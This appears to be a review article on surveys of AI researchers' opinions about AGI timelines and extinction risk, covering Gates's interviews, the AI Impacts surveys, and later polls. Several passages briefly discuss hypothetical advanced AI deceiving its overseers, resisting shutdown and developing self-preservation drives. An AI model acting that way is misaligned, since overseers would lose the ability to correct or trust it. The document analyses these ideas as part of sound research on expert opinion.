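Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers. Among academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both, and the figure for industry was lower by less than the margin of error. This gives little support to Habryka's suggestion that salaries keep people from seeing the danger, although only 28 participants worked in industry, too few to reveal a modest difference. People who accepted both arguments also tended to have a higher h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's papers, and to work at higher-ranked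 universities. These links are only suggestive, because the team compared many pairs of variables without correcting for chance correlations, but they don't fit the idea that only outsiders or weak researchers take the arguments seriously.

### Why some expected no AGI

Of the 73 people who said AGI would come, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers. People who said "never" most often explained that they could not see AGI coming out of current progress.

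Others said that human biology or creativity was special, that an intelligent machine would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain completely. Gates often replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, so it was odd to think engineers never could. A few participants thought people would recognise the danger on the way to AGI and stop. Gates doubted that anyone would stop a project with so much money and power behind it.

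One interviewee objected to the terms of the discussion, calling it "more of a sociological question than it is a technical question", because the problems and methods that people call AI had changed so much in 50 years. The objection resembles arguing about words, one of the replies on Bensinger's list, but this interviewee gave a reason. If "AI" means whatever computers can't quite do yet, forecasting AI in 50 years means forecasting what computers won't quite be able to do then.

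The date of the interviews matters most for the objection about current progress. Several important models came out in April and May 2022, just after Gates finished, and ChatGPT followed in November. Even in early 2022, some participants did not know what existing systems could do. Anyone who said "never" only because of the state of the technology that winter has had good reason to reconsider. New models would have less effect on an objection about consciousness or human nature.

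Researchers who accepted the risk arguments nearly always expected AGI. Those who expected AGI were more likely to accept the arguments, but many still rejected at least one. Convincing a sceptic that AGI is coming might therefore not resolve the disagreement about danger.

### Objections to the two arguments

The most common objection to the alignment argument was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work. The team grouped many different remarks under this label, so its popularity is hard to interpret. Gates found the objection confusing because companies might keep improving their control of AI without ever getting good enough, and might have little commercial reason to go further. Other interviewees said that testing would catch the faults, that designers would choose better goals, or that alignment did not need to be perfect.

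Some participants pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and that society survives even though governments and companies already pursue harmful goals. Gates answered that most humans have little power, and that they share a biology and much of their upbringing, whereas an AI system might have quite alien goals. That reply is weaker when applied to language models, which learn from human writing.

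The interviewee who had questioned what people mean by "AI" also raised a more specific objection, based on GPT-3, which seemed to switch between many personalities picked up from the internet. If one of them wanted to "kill all the humans or even something mundane", the interviewee asked, how far would the others get in the way of its plans? A reader of the transcript replied that developers would work to make such a system more consistent, because the inconsistency that might make it safer also makes it less useful.

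Most objections to instrumental convergence were the familiar ones about better-designed goals and oversight, though some participants wanted other AI systems to do the overseeing. Gates welcomed the idea of oversight but thought a system that reasoned better than its overseers might deceive them. A few participants suggested not telling the AI that it could be switched off, but Gates thought any system able to act in the real world would work this out.

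Gates was most sympathetic to the objection that nobody can predict how a system will fail until it is nearly built. Someone who worried about the alignment problem in the 1950s could have done little about it without knowing about deep learning. Gates agreed that waiting makes sense if AGI is 300 years away, but the objection is weaker for someone who expects AGI in 20 years.

Gates's impression of the interviews does not quite match the later count. In the June talk, Gates said researchers were much less willing to accept the argument about instrumental convergence than the one about alignment. When the team had finished labelling, each argument had 55 supporters, and fewer people had answered the question about instrumental convergence. Perhaps people objected to that argument more forcefully, or the labels missed their reluctance.

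Some researchers who rejected these arguments still worried about AI. Seventeen people said deliberate misuse worried them more than a system with the wrong goals, and eleven said other large dangers were worse than AGI. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thought this had influenced what people said about nuclear war and other threats.

### Knowing the words and knowing the argument

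About 76% of participants had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The first figure overstates how many knew the risk arguments, because "AI safety" can mean preventing almost any harm by a machine. David Duvenaud, a statistics professor who let Gates publish *Interview with David Duvenaud* under his real name, complained that people deliberately confused the subject with "making a robot nanny that won't hurt your kid".

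Knowledge of alignment depended on where people worked. Gates found that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind knew the term, while those at start-ups or working on applications often did not. Some had only seen it on Twitter. Very few participants in any group knew the details of the two arguments, which were often new to them. This fits Bensinger's claim that many researchers had never heard the case properly, and Page's claim that nobody had put it to them clearly.

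But researchers who had never heard of alignment were only a little less likely to accept the argument than those who already knew the term. Of the 57 or so who had never heard of it, 30 accepted the argument at some point after Gates explained it. A researcher can notice the underlying problem without knowing what the safety community calls it, as the neuroscientist apparently did. If familiarity with the term made most of the difference, the gap between the two groups should have been wider. A later questionnaire, built from 42 of these transcripts, tested the effect of familiarity more directly.

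How someone explains the risk may still matter. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports a small pilot study in which 28 authors from the main conferences rated introductory readings on AI safety. They preferred technical pieces written for a machine-learning audience to more philosophical ones, though the pieces they liked may not have persuaded them. Gates's story of the AI chief executive has little technical content, so some participants may have rejected the example rather than the underlying point.

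### What participants revealed about talking at work

When the neuroscientist said the interview had been enjoyable, Gates jokingly asked whether that was a lie. The neuroscientist answered that it was nice to discuss "long-term impacts that you don't talk about" from day to day, and that they would have done it without payment. Earlier in the conversation, the neuroscientist had complained that most conference papers report small improvements without explaining why the systems work, and had blamed the field's incentives, since companies profit from small improvements over their competitors.

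Duvenaud, by contrast, had spent hundreds of hours thinking about AGI and the distant future, and expected AI to start displacing lawyers and other office workers within perhaps five or ten years. When Gates asked whether people at his institution had heard of AI safety or talked about it, he said "Oh, certainly", but he admitted that he had had few long conversations about his own predictions. Gates's reactions made him wonder about them: "Maybe I'm an outlier without realizing it." By the end, he said the main thing he had learned was how unsure he was whether other safety researchers agreed with him.

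Duvenaud also gave a reason for silence that is missing from Bensinger's account. He had started several papers on safety problems but abandoned them halfway because, once he had thought them through, their points seemed too obvious to publish. Usually someone else then published the same idea, and it proved useful. He was a little ashamed of this, and noted that others couldn't see the unfinished work. Anyone counting his safety papers would have underestimated his concern, but he hadn't abandoned them out of fear of his colleagues.

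Neither researcher described being afraid to raise AI risk at work, although Duvenaud's transcript omits some personal passages. The script did not ask about this. The closest question was how participants would like to change their colleagues' views of AI, and only 41 people have recorded answers. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, including everyday problems such as bias. Thirteen wanted them to have better opinions about AGI, and thirteen thought AI was overhyped. Gates tended to ask this question when time allowed or the participant seemed enthusiastic, so the answers can't show what researchers in general think of one another. They do show that people could feel at odds with the field because they wanted more attention to safety or because they were tired of grand claims.

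Of the 97 participants, 83 allowed Gates to publish an anonymised transcript, which is the strongest sign of their openness. Eleven had agreed before their interviews. Gates asked the other 86 in July 2022, and 72 agreed, ten refused and four did not reply. So most participants were comfortable with strangers reading their opinions anonymously, but this is weak evidence of whether they would have repeated those opinions to a grant committee.

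Apart from Duvenaud, only Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, had his transcript published under his own name. His scepticism was already public. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), the blogger jefftk reported that Littman expected human-level machines eventually, but thought them very far off and saw little value in work on long-term AI risk. Littman still sounded unworried on the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's podcast, in *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), where he said of humans and programs, "We're the people, we're in charge here." People who already speak openly have the least to lose by giving their names, so the named transcripts are unlikely to contain hidden opinions.

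Many researchers who were willing to talk about AI risk did not want to work on it. Of the 55 people whose answers on doing alignment research were recorded, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of these wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Three others already worked in the area. Those who declined said it was not their problem, they had other skills and priorities, they were not at the forefront of AI, or they would need to see examples in existing systems. Gates also recalled someone who had tried such work and found it depressing without a community.

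The figure of 13 out of 55 is probably too high for the whole group. Gates tended not to ask this question if people thought AGI would never come or had rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration. If everyone without a recorded answer had said no, the share would be 13 out of 97. Among the 50 people with an answer on both points, about two thirds declined the work, both among those who had accepted the alignment argument and among those who had not. The sceptics Gates did ask may have been unusually open to the idea, but accepting the argument was not enough to make most people change their research.

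### Five to six months later

Near the end of many interviews, Gates asked whether the participant had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said yes. Gates again tended to skip people who seemed unpersuaded or annoyed, so the share among all 97 could be as low as a quarter.

In July 2022, 86 participants were also asked, in the emails about transcripts, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. Eighty-two replied, an unusually high number. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect, and 12 (15%) said the interview had led them to do something new at work. People who had said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect, which suggests they had not said so just to be polite.

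The email did not ask which beliefs had changed, or in which direction. People who had never accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had. Gates's team took this to mean that even unconvinced participants had found the discussion interesting. Some may have accepted the argument later, and others may have become more confident that it was wrong. The study also had no comparison group. By July, everyone in the field had seen the new models of April and May, and participants could easily have credited the interview with changes those models had caused.

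Reports of new action had little to do with what people had said they would do. None of the 12 people who reported doing something new at work were among the 13 who had expressed an interest in alignment research. The 12 had either declined or had no recorded answer. If the interested group had acted as often as those who declined, about three of them would have reported something new, so the difference could be due to chance.

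## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

Katja Grace led all four surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The surveys collected probabilities from thousands of researchers, which Gates's study of 97 people did not, but they collected few of the reasons that Gates recorded. Most of the published criticism concerns the 2023 survey.

### How the 2023 survey worked

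For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from a year of papers at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. Another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing.

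To get replies from people with no special interest in the subject, the team kept the invitation vague and tested whether money would help. It offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent a notice beforehand and at least four reminders. The survey took about 16 minutes.

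To keep the survey short, the software sent most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. The wording of the questions strongly affected the dates people gave. Grace and colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for this to have a 50% chance of being possible, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the chance that it would be possible after 10, 20 and 40 years, and their combined answer implied a 50% chance after 34 years. Pooling the two groups gives a date of 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years.

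### Four questions about disaster

The answers about disaster varied less with wording. Nearly every respondent got two questions on it. The first asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist someday, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the software randomly assigned one of three versions. One version gave future AI advances as the cause, another gave the same cause but added a limit of 100 years, and the third gave human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The table gives the medians and means from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

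| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

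The probability in the second row is higher than in the first, which can't be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. A reader who noticed this in AI Impacts' online summary asked whether the answers were nonsensical. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Even so, respondents can't have had very precise probabilities in mind.

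The question also covered more than extinction. In January 2024, as Scientific American noted, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but a respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking mainly of a world where people survive and permanently lose all power over their future. Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that the survey can't separate the two outcomes, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

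### Hope and fear in the same answers

On average, respondents gave a combined 52% probability to the two good outcomes, 27% to the two bad ones, and the rest to a neutral outcome. Most (68%) thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

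Suppose a respondent gives 30% to an extremely good outcome, 35% to a good one, 15% to a neutral one, 10% to a bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. This person belongs to both the 68% who expect AI to turn out well and the 38% who see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. Quoting only one of these figures makes the field sound much more confident or much more frightened than it was.

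Respondents also read a version of the alignment argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares an advanced AI system to a genie that gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable. Many of Gates's participants had also accepted the argument but declined to work on the problem.

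Russell's text also covers instrumental convergence, but respondents were more doubtful when asked separately what some leading AI systems would be like in 2043. They rated taking actions to gain power the least likely of eleven possible traits, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

When 671 respondents were asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". The wording left unclear whose concerns were meant, so respondents may have been thinking of newspaper readers, colleagues who sign open letters, or both. Researchers could take the risk seriously and still think that most worried people are afraid of the wrong thing. But a worried researcher who knew of this result might well expect colleagues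 to attribute the worry to ignorance.

### By the end of 2024

Respondents gave all of these opinions in October 2023, and some of the expectations behind them now look wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Nine months later, an AI system from Google DeepMind won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By March 2026, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, AI systems were good enough to win it.

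AI Impacts surveyed authors again in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), says the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of the replies, excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%.

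The doubling of the median makes the change look bigger than it was. When the three versions of the question are pooled, the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, and the mean rose from 16.6% to 18.2%. Many answers are exactly 5% or 10% because people like round numbers, so a shift of a few points in that share can move the median from one to the other. The response rate also fell by a third, so some of the change could have come from a somewhat different mix of respondents.

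The forecast dates changed more clearly. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Portfolio also notes that the answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so even the newest results in the series don't measure opinion in 2026.

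### Did enough people answer?

In 2023, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. Critics have said that only a handful of people answered these questions. Grace suspects that they saw about 650 answers listed for one version and assumed that everyone else had skipped it, when the software had given the others a different version. The criticism was partly justified for the 2022 survey, in which 149 people answered the general version and 162 answered the version about losing control.

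Another suspicion is that sceptics quit the survey in disgust halfway through. Grace answers this by assuming the worst case, in which the 5% of respondents who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample and those who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of the rest. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

The low response rate, 15%, is harder to dismiss. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A reader of AI Impacts' summary objected that leading medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below 60%, and suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response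 rate. So 15% is normal for a survey of this kind, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative.

### Did worried people answer more often?

If concerned researchers reply more often than others, the survey could greatly overstate their share. Suppose 40% of respondents are concerned, meaning they give extinction or something similar a probability of at least 10%. Suppose also that 30% of concerned researchers reply to the invitation but only 10% of the others do. Out of every 100 replies, the 40 from concerned researchers then represent about 133 people on the mailing list, and the other 60 represent 600. The true share of concerned researchers would be 133 out of 733, or about 18%.

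If a share *s* of respondents is concerned, and concerned people are *r* times as likely to reply as unconcerned people, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 40%, the true share is 25% if concerned people are twice as likely to reply and 31% if they are one and a half times as likely. If unconcerned people are instead one and a half times as likely to reply, the true share is 50%.

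The reader who worked through the threefold case in the discussion of the summary thought it implausible, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and pointed out that even the largest differences in response between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. Grace and colleagues had measured these differences by looking up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as authors in general.

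Most of these differences had little effect on the answers about risk. For example, 59% of authors with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. People with at least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%. Researchers who took their first degrees in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate would have made the field look less worried than it is.

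The claim that a large minority of researchers gives 10% or more can hold despite a fair amount of bias. The median of 5% is less robust, at least on the question about an extremely bad outcome. If the 58% who answered 5% or more on that question were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be just under half and the true median would be below 5%, though perhaps not far below.

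Grace's best evidence against such a bias comes from people who had barely thought about the subject. The survey asked how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" (for example, they couldn't remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times), the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they fear extinction. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had thought about the subject a great deal, so committed campaigners can't be responsible for the median. A milder bias could remain, since even people with little interest in AI risk might be more willing to reply if the future of AI makes them uneasy.

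This evidence makes it harder to quote the survey as expert opinion. A median of 5% among people who can't remember considering the question looks more like a first reaction than a belief. One defender of the survey conceded this in the discussion of AI Impacts' summary, and thought the lack of reflection was a much bigger problem for interpreting the results than non-response. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection doesn't seem to make the worry disappear, though some of them probably thought about it a lot because they were already worried.

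### People who declined

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could say why, but only twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research. They mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thought that something like 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, but doubted that it was so many. Even if it was, and none of those people were concerned about extinction, a measured share of 40% concerned researchers would mean a true share of about 37%. Twelve people are far too few to show how much opinions affected who took part, and someone who cites lack of time might have found time for a subject that seemed more urgent.

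Two researchers told Scientific American why they didn't take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The question about five outcomes requires that assumption, but the three about extinction do not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She thought such surveys would attract junior people who get less email, which is consistent with the lower response among highly cited authors. She also criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have put other harms first.

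Some critics distrust the survey because its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on extinction risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. In 2022, Grace also sent invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. The interests of AI Impacts and its funders seem more likely to have influenced the choice of questions than the answers. Even so, half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

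### What an answer of 5% means

People who type 5% may mean something far smaller. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might pick a low whole number without considering that 5% is one chance in twenty. Non-experts in another study gave vastly lower estimates when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace finds this explanation unconvincing because a person who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1%. It also can't account for all of the many respondents who answered 10%, 25% or 50%.

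Another reader of AI Impacts' summary suspected that many people use 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". This is more plausible, and it fits both the odd result about losing control and the jump in the median between 2023 and 2024. If so, the typical respondent thinks the danger is real but unlikely, and there is no meaningful difference between an answer of 5% and one of 3% or 8%.

The broadest criticism is that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates, so collecting thousands of them is pointless. Dietterich told Scientific American that most respondents don't analyze the risks carefully, and that he would rather fund research that assesses each risk properly. Grace agrees that the answers are not reliable forecasts. But the survey did show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. Grace adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because a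 decision to speed up or restrict a technology already depends on a guess about its benefits and harms.

Both are right about different uses of the survey. It is a poor guide to the actual probability of extinction, since the answers differ so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. It is much better evidence of what researchers will say when asked anonymously.

### Asking for the biggest worry

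O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as experts on the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their University College London survey, run in June and July 2024, instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Deliberate malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), while existential risk got 3.4%.

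The 3% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that Karanam did most of the sorting by hand and that it involved subjective judgment. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), which included the loss of meaning in people's lives. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%. But the misuse categories should then be combined too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Under either grouping, most researchers thought first of what people would do with AI. Karanam also says the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

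This is consistent with the AI Impacts results. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation came first there too, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening.

But someone who sincerely believes there is a one in twenty chance of human extinction ought to worry about that more than almost any harm from fake videos. So few people mentioned extinction unprompted, which suggests that many don't often think about it. Others may hold the belief but treat it as somebody else's problem, like the neuroscientist Gates interviewed. Researchers can use a direct question to find views that people rarely think about, which an open question is more likely to miss because it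 tends to bring up worries already on their minds. Fear of colleagues probably doesn't explain the gap between answers to the two kinds of question, since respondents had little reason to hide an opinion in a survey form.

O'Donovan and colleagues' sample was larger than AI Impacts' but probably more self-selected. They emailed 99,516 people with papers on a public repository, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. AI Impacts' own rate of 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so a fair comparison would use a figure between 4% and 7.6%. Grace also criticises the team for excluding 20% of completed surveys, though AI Impacts later removed 23%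 of its replies for 2024.

Of the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. But only 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while 40% did not, according to Tech Brew (2025). About half (51%) agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, was inevitable. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI.

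### A small poll in October 2026

The most recent figures come from the news site Cybernews, which polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, presents the majority for slowing or suspending development as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners.

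The poll also included a question about AI that helps build better versions of itself with little human involvement. Nearly a third (30.4%) thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another third called this somewhat plausible, and 7.8% said it was not plausible. Respondents weren't asked to estimate the chance of extinction, so these answers can't extend the AI Impacts series. A "major risk" could be much less severe than extinction, and "plausible" is as vague here as it was in Michael and colleagues' survey. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one.

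When Cybernews asked respondents for the greatest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. That last figure is five times the share who raised alignment and control in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, where respondents wrote their own answers. Two years of progress may have increased this worry. But Cybernews had respondents choose from broad categories, and people can easily pick from a list a danger they would not have thought of themselves.

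The poll's main weakness is its sample. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random and everyone had replied, the share of the whole field that wanted to slow or suspend development could easily have been 45% or 65% rather than 55%. Playtech gives no response rate. It says 43.7% of respondents came from Europe and 21.4% from North America, and that anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, including a preprint, could count as a researcher. The poll also followed weeks of public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, which may have changed researchers' minds or encouraged the worried ones to reply. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted a lot since then, but we can't tell how much from the Cybernews poll, because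 it asked a different question and had only 103 respondents.

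## Does unfamiliarity explain disagreement? A survey of 111 experts

Neither AI Impacts nor Cybernews tested whether their sceptical respondents knew the arguments they were rejecting. In a survey published in February 2025, Field asked 111 experts what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the terms that safety researchers use. Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. If so, many sceptics are closer to having no view than to holding a firm one, and a good explanation should change their minds. The results support Field's conclusion only weakly, and some count against it.

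Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. All the respondents had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year. Most of the safety researchers came from a single summer fellowship in Cambridge. Field was also a fellow there, and the fellowship funded the survey. Respondents rated nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, read a short, randomly chosen text, and then rated the statements again. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

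### Concerned, but not alarmed

The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement before the reading. The last three columns are average ratings, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The statements are shortened.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
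| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
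| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but Field counts at most ten of them. All nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people rated the statements. The industry averages are consistent with a group of fourteen.

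Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

One person can consistently think that a risk is overstated and that researchers should be concerned about it, because a risk can be smaller than other people claim and still deserve some attention. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% may think a colleague's estimate of 50% is absurd and still find 2% far too high to ignore.

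Respondents may also have pictured different catastrophes. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that the pressing danger was unethical companies rather than evil AI. Another pointed to slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Either could think people exaggerate the danger of AI turning on humanity and still want researchers to worry about other disasters.

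The 77% who agreed that researchers should be concerned did not have to put that concern ahead of others, so their agreement is weak evidence about priorities. Similarly, most of AI Impacts' respondents called the alignment problem important without ranking work on it above work on other problems.

### Tools and agents

Field found that some of the beliefs tended to go together and described two outlooks. In the "controllable tool" outlook, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" outlook, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who leaned towards the first outlook also tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with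 1.8 among those who never wanted it built, though that last group was only about 7% of respondents.

It makes sense that these beliefs go together, because some are reasons for others. If an AI system has no goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off, and one of the main arguments for catastrophe fails. A respondent who accepted that premise and reasoned from it would reach the whole "tool" outlook without belonging to any camp.

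Field also describes the experts themselves as falling into two groups, but the evidence for this is weaker. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25 in size, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so they could be linked even if many respondents didn't fit the pattern. At least a fifth of the sample held one belief from each outlook, calling the risks overstated but also wanting researchers to be concerned.

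### What respondents knew

Field asked respondents to rate their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, and scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The most obscure was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

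About 47% of the experts knew the alignment problem at least fairly well, and 21% knew instrumental convergence that well. Another 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the rest knew a little about it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which is too low.

Many of these experts were also unfamiliar with some specialist terms in machine learning. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The gap between 63% and 41% is smaller than Field's word "striking" might suggest. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked their ratings. Someone who knows the coffee-fetching robot example understands the main idea of instrumental convergence, but might tick "never heard of it".

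Respondents who knew the safety terms were somewhat less sceptical. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field bases the argument that unfamiliarity causes scepticism mainly on differences like these.

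### How strong is the link?

Respondents who were familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.05 to −0.40.

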